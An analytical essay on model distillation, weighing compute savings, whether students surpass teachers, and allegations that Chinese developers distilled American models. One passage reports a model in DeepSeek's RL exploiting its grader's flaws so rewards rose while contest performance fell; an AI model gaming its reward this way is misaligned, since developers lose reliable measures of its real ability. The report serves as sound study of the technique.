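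Epoch AI finds the third route, training on a rival's outputs, the most promising for a poorer company. It thinks the saving may be several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. DeepSeek's students needed several times less pre-training compute than they would have without distillation, judging by their GPQA scores, but orders of magnitude less judging by their MATH scores. These estimates are so far apart that neither test is a good guide to the saving across all of a model's abilities.

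The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. The speed of OpenAI's mini models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the originals, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. An outsider would probably save less, because OpenAI has full access to its own teacher models.

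Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several but does not close it. A company that wants only a few narrow skills can save much more.

It adds four caveats:

- Small students lose some of what their teachers can do. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.
- A distilled model may do well on the benchmarks its developer aimed at and worse elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models often struggle with questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.
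- Leading companies can keep their best models to themselves or to selected customers.
- To make a model reason well across many kinds of task, the follower will probably still have to set up the tasks and run RL itself.

The saving is also smaller if it applies only to the final training run. If final runs take a share $f$ of a company's compute and distillation makes them $s$ times cheaper, the company as a whole saves by a factor of

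$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If final training runs take a third of a company's compute and distillation cuts their compute fivefold, the company's total falls by a factor of only about 1.4. The one third is an illustration, but Epoch AI's finding about MiniMax and Zhipu suggests that the true share is well under half. Distillation may also reduce the compute needed for experiments, because a company that already has good worked examples needs fewer trials to find out how to make them. Epoch AI's several-fold saving can narrow the overall gap only if it extends to experiments, and the evidence from benchmarks doesn't show whether it does.

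### How much of the work RL does

Epoch AI's last caveat is now central to the dispute over distillation. In August 2026, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that developers now distil during RL, which makes distillation matter more. Lambert replied that distillation matters less than it used to. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers accounted for much of a model's improvement over its base when developers did little RL, but it accounts for a smaller part now that they do far more.

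Lambert thinks the teacher's answers are only the start of a long process. The developer first collects around a million prompts, which is often the hardest part, and gets good answers to them. It then generates more answers, filters them, trains on the best and improves the result with a lot of reinforcement learning. He expects a teacher to help most when a developer enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A frontier model's answers could give a follower its first set of examples there.

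He also says the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, two projects that publish their training data, have had great difficulty switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model often works better. If that holds for larger developers too, a follower loses less than one might expect when a company withholds its best model.

R1-Zero is the best evidence that a developer can do without any examples from a teacher. DeepSeek gave V3's base model 32 problems at each training step and had it attempt each one 16 times, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Rewards depended only on whether the final answer was correct, or whether code passed a set of tests, and on whether the model used the required format. On the hardest problems in MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Words that signal rechecking, such as "wait" and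 "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent.

R1-Zero beat the finished R1 on GPQA, by 75.8% to 71.5%. It was much worse at skills that earned no reward. For example, it scored 46.6% on a test of following explicit instructions, while R1 scored 83.3%. R1-Zero may have had a little indirect help from the OpenAI answers in its base model's training data.

The other models DeepSeek made while developing R1 show how much RL a set of examples can replace. They all used the same base model, which scored 15.6% on AIME 2024 at the start of RL.

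| Training given to V3's base model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| RL alone (R1-Zero) | 77.9 |
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand starter examples | 59.0 |
| The same, followed by RL | 74.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples | 78.1 |
| The same, followed by more RL (R1) | 79.8 |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples gave the model most of the improvement that took R1-Zero 10,400 steps of RL. Fine-tuning on the full 800,000 samples matched R1-Zero's score, and the RL that followed added less than two points. But about 600,000 of those samples were correct solutions that DeepSeek had collected from a model it had trained with RL. DeepSeek needed RL to produce the reasoning, and could then pass it on through fine-tuning with little compute.

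R1-Zero shows that a teacher is unnecessary, but the other models show that a follower with a good teacher can skip much of the RL needed to reach abilities the teacher already has, at least in mathematics. If the follower loses access to the teacher, it can do as DeepSeek did and have its own model try many times, train it on the correct attempts, and repeat. This takes more compute and requires a base model that sometimes gets the answer right.

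### The teacher as cleaner and grader

CNAS rates distillation more highly because it counts uses of a teacher beyond fine-tuning, including cleaning data and grading attempts during RL. It also argues that the gains compound, because the results of post-training can improve the data for the next base model. Because the teacher runs on American chips, the follower can use its own chips for other work.

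Developers do clean data this way. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba used its earlier Qwen2 models to score and filter the pre-training data, sort it by subject and write new material in mathematics and code. The gains therefore carry over from one generation to the next, but Alibaba got them from its own models. Paying for a frontier model to do the same work would be very expensive. Running a 72-billion-parameter model once over 18 trillion tokens takes about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three quarters of the compute needed to pre-train the 32B Qwen base model. A frontier model is more likely to be worth its price for cleaning small sets of valuable examples.

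Distillation saves the follower a modest amount of chip time, and a larger amount of work by sparing it from building the teacher. CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges reported in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed about 5,000 chip-hours to generate 4.3 billion tokens of samples, so at the same rate, generating that many tokens would take between 170,000 and 460,000 chip-hours. That is 7% to 17% of the chip-hours used to pre-train DeepSeek's V3, and the total was divided among DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

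CNAS also says that, even divided among the three companies, this volume exceeds R1's fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude. An equal share would be 50 to 130 billion tokens, roughly 10 to 30 times R1's 4.3 billion. But the shares were far from equal. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which at the same length per exchange would contain fewer tokens than R1's fine-tuning data.

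In some of its exchanges with Claude, DeepSeek had it grade answers against a set of criteria, according to Anthropic's list, which Interconnects quotes. This let Claude serve as a reward model, which scores attempts in reinforcement learning (RL). CNAS thinks such grading will matter more as tasks get harder. Judging whether a large codebase has been converted to another programming language without breaking anything takes a very capable model, whereas almost any program can check a sum.

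The numbers support Lambert's objection that the strongest models cost too much to use as graders. R1-Zero made 512 attempts at each training step, so even if DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges for grading, they would have covered fewer than 300 of the 10,400 steps. He suspects that DeepSeek used them for a small experiment or to get a model of its own started.

A follower could still benefit from training its own grader on a frontier model's judgements, and could then run that grader as often as it liked. DeepSeek trained the model that judged R1's helpfulness on only 66,000 pairs of answers, with V3 deciding which answer in each pair was better. So even if a follower couldn't afford to have a frontier model grade every attempt, it could probably afford enough judgements to train a grader.

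DeepSeek's experience also supports Lambert's other objection, that grading by models is messy. When DeepSeek used its helpfulness grader in RL, the model learned to exploit the grader's flaws, and its rewards rose while its programming contest results got worse. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Model graders worked well when they had a correct answer to compare with, but a follower hardly needs the world's best model for that. A frontier grader would be most useful for long, open-ended tasks, where DeepSeek found grading least reliable. A stronger grader might be harder to exploit, but neither CNAS nor Lambert cites an experiment comparing a frontier grader with a follower's own.

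Nobody has measured the combined effect of these uses. CNAS says a proper test would mean training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Without such a test, CNAS reasons that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't go to this much trouble unless distillation helped them. That is a fair inference, but it shows only that distillation is worth its cost, which is small compared with that of pre-training.

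### What the follower must own

Even Anthropic, which made the accusations, accepts part of premise 2. It said that distillation at scale still requires advanced chips, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief Asia. DeepSeek drew a similar lesson from R1-Zero, writing that a developer needs "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources" to bring out a base model's ability to reason. A follower near the frontier needs a base model, chips, skilled staff and a supply of training tasks, whatever the teacher contributes.

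Epoch AI thought that most of the difficulty in making R1 was getting a good base model. A stronger base model solves more problems at the start of reinforcement learning, so it receives rewards more often and has more to learn from.

The follower needs chips for much more than fine-tuning. RL is especially demanding because the model has to write its attempts one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI's early estimate of R1-Zero's RL cost was about $1 million, which assumed the model made 65,536 attempts at each step. The model actually made 512, or 128 times fewer, but the RL still cost $202,000, about a fifth of the estimate. If the attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, each chip-hour of RL did about a tenth as much arithmetic as a chip-hour of V3's pre-training. Counting operations therefore understates the cost of RL.

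Distillation can replace some of this RL. A Hugging Face survey cites Alibaba's report that training small Qwen3 models to match a larger one took about a tenth of the chip time of RL and gave better results. But Alibaba owned the larger model. According to the survey, several other leading developers now merge separate RL-trained experts into one model, as DeepSeek did for V4. NVIDIA used more than ten such teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra. A developer using this method has to pay to train the teachers as well as the student.

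Experiments add to the compute a developer needs. To choose good settings for Qwen2.5, Alibaba trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on up to 600 billion tokens. A single run at both limits would take about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, at least 20 times as much as DeepSeek needed to fine-tune its 32B student. DeepSeek tried RL on a model of about 30 billion parameters before it trained R1. It also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and using a search method like the one in the Go program AlphaGo, but gave up on both. DeepSeek could not have learned from a teacher's answers which of these methods to use.

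Using the chips efficiently takes skilled engineers. V3 uses only a small part of its network for each token, which reduces arithmetic but requires the chips to exchange large amounts of data. DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to reduce the delays this causes, but Epoch AI estimates that the chips reached only about 23% of their top speed.

The last requirement is tasks that a model can attempt and a program can check, which developers call environments. R1 improved less where it lacked enough of them. Software engineering tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little RL on them, and R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real programming problems, compared with V3's 42.0%. In mathematics, where checking is quick, R1 roughly doubled V3's AIME score.

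American companies buy much of this material from firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay experts to write and assess it. China has no comparable industry, and CNAS takes this as a sign that Chinese developers depend on distillation. Interconnected, a newsletter whose writer visited most of China's leading AI companies in 2026, agrees that distillation makes up for missing data, but only at some companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are independent and short of data, while the AI teams at Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw on their parent companies' other businesses. Interconnected expects losing access to distillation to be a temporary setback, because demand for such data would soon attract new suppliers, who could enter the business easily.

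That seems right about the written examples, since China has plenty of experts who could produce them. But it may be too optimistic about speed, because one Chinese team told the newsletter's writer it had already tried local suppliers and found their work poor. Expert answers also don't replace environments, which the developer needs for RL with or without a teacher.

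## Whether a student can surpass its teacher

Premise 3 is that training on a teacher's outputs does not carry a student past the teacher. The argument for it is short. Write $p_T$ for the probabilities the teacher gives to the possible answers to a question and $p_S$ for the student's. Training by imitation minimises the cross-entropy between them, which splits into two parts:

$$H(p_T, p_S) = H(p_T) + \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$$

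The first part measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and the student can't change it. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible student by this measure is therefore an exact copy of the teacher, and if the teacher answers 54% of questions correctly, so does the copy.

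*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a student can't have a higher expected score than its best teacher if it perfectly imitates answers from a teacher picked at random for each question. The student learns the average of the teachers' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores.

The proof is sound, but it needs a good many assumptions:

- The student trains on everything the teacher returns, mistakes included.
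- There is one teacher, or several that answer the same questions equally often.
- The student picks its answers at random according to the probabilities it has learned, instead of always giving the likeliest one.
- Nothing else shapes the student, such as correct answers, ordinary text or rewards.
- The student has no knowledge of its own that would favour a right answer over the teacher's wrong one.
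- There is enough training data for the student to match the teacher everywhere.

A developer can break most of these on purpose, and some fail without anyone trying.

### Throwing away the wrong answers

The easiest assumption to break is that the student trains on everything. Suppose a teacher faces 100 problems. It solves 50 of them with probability 0.9 per attempt, 30 with probability 0.3, and the other 20 never. With eight attempts, the chance of solving a problem at least once is $1-(1-p)^8$, which gives these averages:

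| Problems | Chance per attempt | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 28.3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | – | 54 | 78.3 |

A developer who collects eight of the teacher's answers to each problem and keeps those that a reliable checker accepts has correct solutions to about 78 problems. A student that learned them perfectly would solve 24 more problems than the teacher solves in a single attempt. More attempts would bring the total close to 80 but never past it, because the teacher cannot solve the other 20.

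The student still imitates the teacher, but with the teacher's mistakes removed. The teacher could also reach 78 if it had eight attempts and the same checker. Filtering raises the student's limit from what the teacher usually gets right to what it gets right at least occasionally, and the student can then get it right in one attempt.

The example makes the large assumption that what the student learns carries over to new problems of the same kind. The developer already has the solutions to these 100 problems, so the student is useful only if it improves on new ones, and a student that had merely memorised the solutions would not. For the gain to carry over, the teacher's successes on the 30 harder problems must share something the student can learn, such as a method the teacher knows but rarely tries. If the teacher was guessing, there is nothing to learn. Generalisation could also work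 in the student's favour, because a method that solves the 30 might solve some of the 20 as well, though the example rules this out.

Two practical difficulties also reduce the gain. First, eight attempts at every problem produce about 432 correct solutions on average, of which 360 belong to the 50 problems the teacher already solves reliably. Unless the developer limits the number of solutions per problem, most of the training goes to those 50 problems. Second, the checker can accept wrong answers. If it accepts 5% of them, about a third of the 20 unsolvable problems will end up with at least one false solution in the training data.

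DeepSeek's work on R1 probably includes a real case of a student surpassing its teacher. After fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples, the base model scored four points higher on AIME than the RL-trained version that apparently wrote most of them. This is weak evidence because the test is small and the training set included other material, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from the example.

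Where no checker exists, a developer might predict which of the teacher's answers are right. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small network to make this prediction from the teacher's internal activity as the teacher answers, and trains the student only on the answers predicted to be right. The student can then serve as the next teacher, and the gains build up over several rounds. But the owner of a closed model does not show customers its internal activity, so a competitor would need another way to find the right answers.

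### Averaging out the mistakes

A competitor can ask a model the same question several times and keep the most common answer. A student does something similar if it always gives its most likely answer, which developers arrange by setting the temperature close to zero. Zhang and colleagues show that this can let a student outperform its teachers, and they tested it on chess.

The researchers used about a billion games people played on the website Lichess in 2023 to train models with 50 million parameters. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The training data included the moves and results, but no ratings or rules. They rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce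 a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of about 1500, well above every player whose games they had learned from. They did not surpass those players at the normal temperature, where the ceiling argument applies.

A weak player often plays sensibly for most of a game and then makes one terrible move. Different weak players make these mistakes in different positions, so the most common move in any position is usually decent. Choosing that move raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but it raised it by more than five in a few positions, and those positions probably decided games.

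The 1500 model did no better than the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger players make too many of the same mistakes, which voting can't remove. They think a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who errs at random, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In common positions, the higher-rated group chose a narrower range of moves, which is consistent with this explanation. They also caution that their results show a model removing errors, and give no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

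In the example with 100 problems, voting can help a lot or do harm. On the 50 easier problems, the right answer is the most common one, so a student that always gives the most common answer solves them all. On the 30 harder ones, the right answer appears 30% of the time. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one is still the most common, and the student scores 80 without a checker. If the teacher keeps making the same mistake on a harder problem, the student will make it every time and score 50, below the teacher's 54. A developer can't tell from the answers alone which of these is happening.

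The owner of a language model can reduce its random errors by running it at a lower temperature, which is impossible with a 1000-rated chess player, or by taking its most common answer over several attempts. A student that has only averaged out its teacher's random errors has therefore not surpassed what the teacher could do when run this way.

A student can gain more from several teachers than from one. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a large network of invented facts, gave simulated experts partly false versions of it, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When each expert had 20% of the facts right and made different mistakes from the others, a model trained on text from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. Again, this worked only at low temperature.

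They then let the experts specialise. Each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about those, and with enough experts the model could still become accurate overall. The ceiling argument fails here because better-informed experts now supply more of the text on each subject.

The last case in Abreu and colleagues' taxonomy is the most interesting for premise 3 because it concerns questions that none of the experts can answer. One expert might know where a person was born, and another who governs that town. They argue that a model trained on both can learn to combine such facts if combining them is simpler than memorising every answer separately. The student would then surpass every teacher on these questions, but this depends on it generalising well, as the filtering example also did.

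A company that distils several rivals' models could send programming questions to the model that is best at programming and mathematics questions to the one that is best at mathematics. The student might then score higher overall than any single teacher, though the best teacher in each subject would still set the limit there. Developers use the same approach to merge their own RL-trained specialists because, as Hugging Face explains, skills from one round of RL tend to fade during the next. These specialists are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model. Voting across rival companies' models is less promising than the experiment with 100 experts suggests, because those models learned from much of the same web text and probably share many mistakes.

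### When the student already knows better

The students discussed so far had no prior abilities of their own. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied students that were far more capable than their teachers. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used weak models supervising strong ones as a stand-in.

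They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to make the teacher, and had it label new examples. They fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, errors and all. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{large model trained on correct answers} - \text{teacher}}$$

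If the teacher scored 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the student would have recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, each reduced to a choice between two answers, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between its teacher's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct answers. This rose to nearly 80%, close to GPT-3.5's level, when the researchers changed the training to encourage the student to be confident in its own predictions. The method did poorly at predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, and no single version worked well on every kind of task.

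Burns and colleagues argue that the student had already learned to do the tasks in pre-training, and the labels only showed it which task to do. Reproducing the teacher's mistakes would have been harder than doing the task properly. Theoretical work supports this. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises earlier results in which the gain appears when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes, and grows with the mismatch between the two models. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes this explanation, since its student starts with knowledge of the features that matter for each task.

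Later experiments show that the effect is fragile. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), image-recognition students recovered much of the gap when the teacher was nearly as good as they could become, but little when it was far behind. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), students trained with a confidence term like the one Burns and colleagues used recovered 61% of the gap on one set of science questions and −11% on a set of yes-or-no questions, meaning they did worse than their GPT-2 teacher. Using the teacher's labels more selectively raised these figures to 65% and 15%.

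Whether a student surpasses its teacher depends partly on the amount of training data. When Busbridge and colleagues trained students larger than their teachers on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens, the students did better than the teachers only while data was limited. With enough data, the students' error rose again until it matched the teachers'. This fits the ceiling argument that, given enough examples, a student that can copy its teacher exactly will do so, mistakes included. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies simple linear models in which student and teacher have the same capacity and learn by the same rule. It too finds that the student's advantage occurs at an intermediate number of examples.

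These results mostly don't apply to the usual complaint about distillation, in which a follower learns from a model stronger than its own. The students in these experiments surpassed their teachers because they started out stronger, and they still did worse than they would have if trained on correct answers. A follower could benefit in a subject where its own model is already better, or by using its previous model to train the next one. In both cases, it must already have the ability from its own pre-training.

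### Copies that beat their originals

A student can surpass its teacher even when the two have the same design. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier in the usual way, then trained a second network of the same design, from a fresh random start, to match the first one's probabilities. The second network was often better. They tested four DenseNets, a type of image network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. The smallest had an error rate of 18.25%, and its student had an error rate of 16.95%, almost as good as an original with several times as many parameters. The other three students improved on their teachers by between 0.8 and 1 percentage point.

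This result isn't a clear counterexample to the ceiling argument, even though the students trained only on the teacher's outputs, because the teacher's mistakes were in effect already missing from the data. Networks like these usually classify all their training pictures correctly, as Furlanello and colleagues point out, and make their errors on pictures they haven't seen. The students copied the teacher on the training pictures, so they received the correct answers along with some extra information about how categories resemble each other.

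Their language models fit this reading. The teachers were far from perfect on their training text, and the copies improved only when they trained on that text as well as the teachers' predictions. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 80.05 to 76.97 for one design and from 71.87 to 68.56 for another.

The gains were also uneven. On CIFAR-10, an easier collection with ten categories, five copies improved and three got slightly worse. Having each copy teach the next soon stopped helping. Averaging the predictions of several generations did help, but *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that averaging independently trained networks worked better. Successive copies presumably share too many mistakes, as the 1500-rated chess players did.

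Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, brought the question to the pre-training of language models. They trained 24 teachers, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and on six amounts of text from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Each then helped to train a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. The student learned from real text and from the teacher's probabilities together:

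$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher counts. The researchers compared the result with the same student trained on text alone.

A teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same amount of text but from a different random start, improved the student's average accuracy on 15 tests by 1.5%. Even a smaller teacher trained on less text, with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens, improved it by 1.3%. A teacher of the student's own size helped more than the strongest teacher. After 300 billion tokens of training, it improved accuracy by 4.3%, while the 8-billion-parameter teacher improved it by 2.8%, another instance of the capacity gap.

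The improvement from the weak teacher is small. The percentages are relative, so for a student that scores about 40%, an improvement of 1.3% is about half a point. The same teacher made the student slightly worse at predicting text, both the kind it had trained on and other kinds. Lu and Liu also tried six values of $\alpha$ for each teacher and reported the best one for each measure, which exaggerates small differences. Teachers trained on only 10 billion tokens made the student worse if they were no larger than the student.

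The student would have beaten this teacher without any distillation. The best $\alpha$ was 0.2, which put four fifths of the weight on real text, and training on the teacher alone generally did worse than a mixture. The experiment shows that a weak teacher can add a little to a student that is also learning from another source. This may be useful to a frontier developer, whose best available teacher is often its own previous model.

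A competitor can't use this on a closed service, because the method needs the teacher's probability for every possible next token throughout pre-training. The same limit applies to the born-again networks and to Busbridge and colleagues' experiments. Filtering and voting need only text, as does the basic form of weak-to-strong training, since an answer to a yes-or-no question is already a usable label.

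### Adding a reward

A teacher's probabilities and a checker can also work together. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to a problem, and training moves the probability of each token it wrote towards the teacher's. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. OPD*, argue that some of these corrections fix a wrong step while others only change the wording, so the student shouldn't give them equal weight. Their method estimates, for each token, whether following the teacher more closely would make a correct final answer more likely. The estimate, $c_t$, sets the weight of the correction:

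$$w_t = \text{clip}(1 + \lambda c_t,\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max})$$

Here $\lambda$ controls how strongly the estimate affects each weight, and clipping keeps the weight between two positive limits. When $\lambda = 0$, every weight is 1 and the method becomes ordinary on-policy distillation.

The main experiment used the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 as the teacher and the 1.7-billion-parameter version as the student. The scores are average percentages on five mathematics tests and three programming tests.

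| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 22.6 | 41.4 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 25.3 | 43.4 |
| The same with a separate RL objective added | 25.6 | 43.7 |
| Dr. OPD | 35.0 | 48.4 |
| Teacher | 34.1 | 52.7 |

The student surpassed a teacher more than twice its size in mathematics, but in programming it improved without catching up. The student trained with a separate RL objective also had access to rewards but gained almost nothing from them, which suggests that how the reward enters training matters a great deal.

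The mathematics result warrants caution. The student led by 0.9 points and was ahead on only three of the five tests. Wang and colleagues checked the models on the test problems every ten steps and reported the best version of each, which makes the scores somewhat too high. Of the five positive values of $\lambda$ they tried, only 0.4 took the student past the teacher, and the others gave scores between 27.8 and 33.1. When they started from the base version of the same student, before Alibaba's post-training, it reached only 18.6.

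The small student surpassed a teacher that still had a lot of room for improvement. After RL, the same 4-billion-parameter teacher scored 55.2 on these tests.

Another experiment used that RL-trained model as the teacher and its earlier version as the student. Dr. OPD raised the student's score from 34.1 to 57.8, 2.6 points above the teacher. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 55.6 without any rewards, so most of the student's improvement came from copying the teacher, although the reward accounted for most of the 2.6-point lead. The paper doesn't report what RL alone would have achieved in the same number of steps, so it is hard to say how much the teacher and the reward each contributed.

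The ceiling argument still applies to this method in one sense, because Wang and colleagues prove that with any fixed positive weights, a student that matched the teacher perfectly would be optimal. But they stopped training after 50 steps, and a smaller student may never be able to match the teacher. The argument covers only the end point of completely successful imitation. It doesn't rule out a student becoming better than the teacher at some point before then, and a reward can steer training toward such points.

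Dr. OPD needs the teacher's probability for every token the student writes, so it suits a company that distils its own model or an open-weight one. A customer of a closed service could ask the teacher for written comments on the student's answers, but these are a much coarser signal, and these experiments didn't test them.

### Where the ceiling holds

A follower that only imitates a model stronger than its own usually doesn't surpass it. Exceptions occur when voting can remove the teacher's errors, when several teachers have different strengths, or when the student already knew better than its teacher. A follower can make some use of the first two, but they mostly help it combine its teachers' existing abilities in one model and perform them more reliably.

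Filtered imitation raises the limit on the student. If a checker can pick out the teacher's occasional successes, a student trained on them can beat the teacher's ordinary performance. The limit is roughly what the teacher can solve in many attempts, and how close the student gets depends on how well it generalises. Filtering is standard practice for mathematics and code, so premise 3 is already wrong in those fields if it means that a student can never outscore its teacher.

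The ceiling argument no longer applies when distillation is followed by RL, because RL rewards answers that pass the check rather than resemblance to the teacher. The best possible student is therefore the one that passes most often, whatever its teacher could do. Suppose that on one of the 20 problems the teacher never solves, the distilled student succeeds in 5% of its attempts, perhaps because its base model learned something the teacher's did not. A group of 16 attempts will contain at least one success 56% of the time, and RL can then make such successes more common. The teacher may have helped the student reach 5%, but the gain beyond the teacher comes entirely from the student's own attempts and the checker.

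How far RL can take the student from there is less certain. If Yang Yue and colleagues are right that RL mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do occasionally, the student is limited by what it can occasionally do itself instead of by what its teacher can do. DeepSeek's RL added little to R1 after fine-tuning had produced most of the gains, but it brought R1-Zero close to R1's AIME score without a teacher's examples.

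Premise 3 is therefore true of copying but has little bearing on a company that copies first and then trains its model further. Such a company can surpass its teacher, but it does so through the further training, which distillation doesn't supply.

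## What the record of Chinese developers shows

Experiments on small models give only a rough idea of what distillation does for a company competing near the frontier. The Chinese developers that American companies accuse of distilling their models are the obvious companies to look at. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence that these developers distill American models, but very little evidence of how much it has helped them.

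### What the Americans allege

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of its 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax mostly targeted agentic coding, in which a model completes a long programming task by itself. Moonshot also targeted data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. Anthropic traced the exchanges through IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

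Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger numbers. The daily averages in the table are the totals divided by the number of days in each period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning |
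| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning, later cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Coding sessions and conversations |

The five totals add up to about 190 million. DeepSeek's use of Claude grew most sharply. In two weeks of July it had 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

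These totals show how heavily the companies used Claude, but they are only a loose guide to how much their models learned from it, because an exchange didn't necessarily become a training example. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed its answers back, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training infrastructure and RL environments, which isn't distillation but could be worth as much.

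Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* objected that people in Washington were accusing a whole country when Anthropic had named three developers. Anthropic's September report covers seven, adding Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Interconnected had thought that Alibaba, by far the heaviest user, was among the companies with enough data from their parent's other businesses. Either that data was not enough, or Alibaba distilled because doing so was cheap and convenient, whether or not it needed to.

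CISA (the American civilian cybersecurity agency), the NSA and the FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and another developer, StepFun, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies believe these six have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their accusations are broader than Anthropic's evidence, which comes from its own service.

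The agencies also dispute the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training, saying it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. At the price Epoch AI listed for OpenAI's o1, about $60 per million tokens, even ten billion tokens would have cost only $600,000. The omitted cost is large only if it includes a share of what OpenAI spent on developing the teacher model.

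Reuters looked for evidence that did not come from the accusers by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It published the results in November, and they appear in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, collected about 5,000 answers from o1 in 2024, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. These projects were open and tiny compared with what Anthropic alleges, so they show that distillation is ordinary in China but do not confirm the alleged large covert campaigns. Reuters also found that Beijing encourages distillation to spread AI through manufacturing,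 but it found no instruction to distil American models.

### What China answers

Beijing has denied the accusations and called American threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying", according to ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected*. In private, its officials were more conciliatory. The Straits Times reports that when the US Commerce Department raised the matter at meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, though they promised nothing specific. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls it a widely accepted industry technique. According to the Hindustan Times, few Chinese researchers think it is wrong to train on American models, since American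 companies built those models from text they took from the internet for free.

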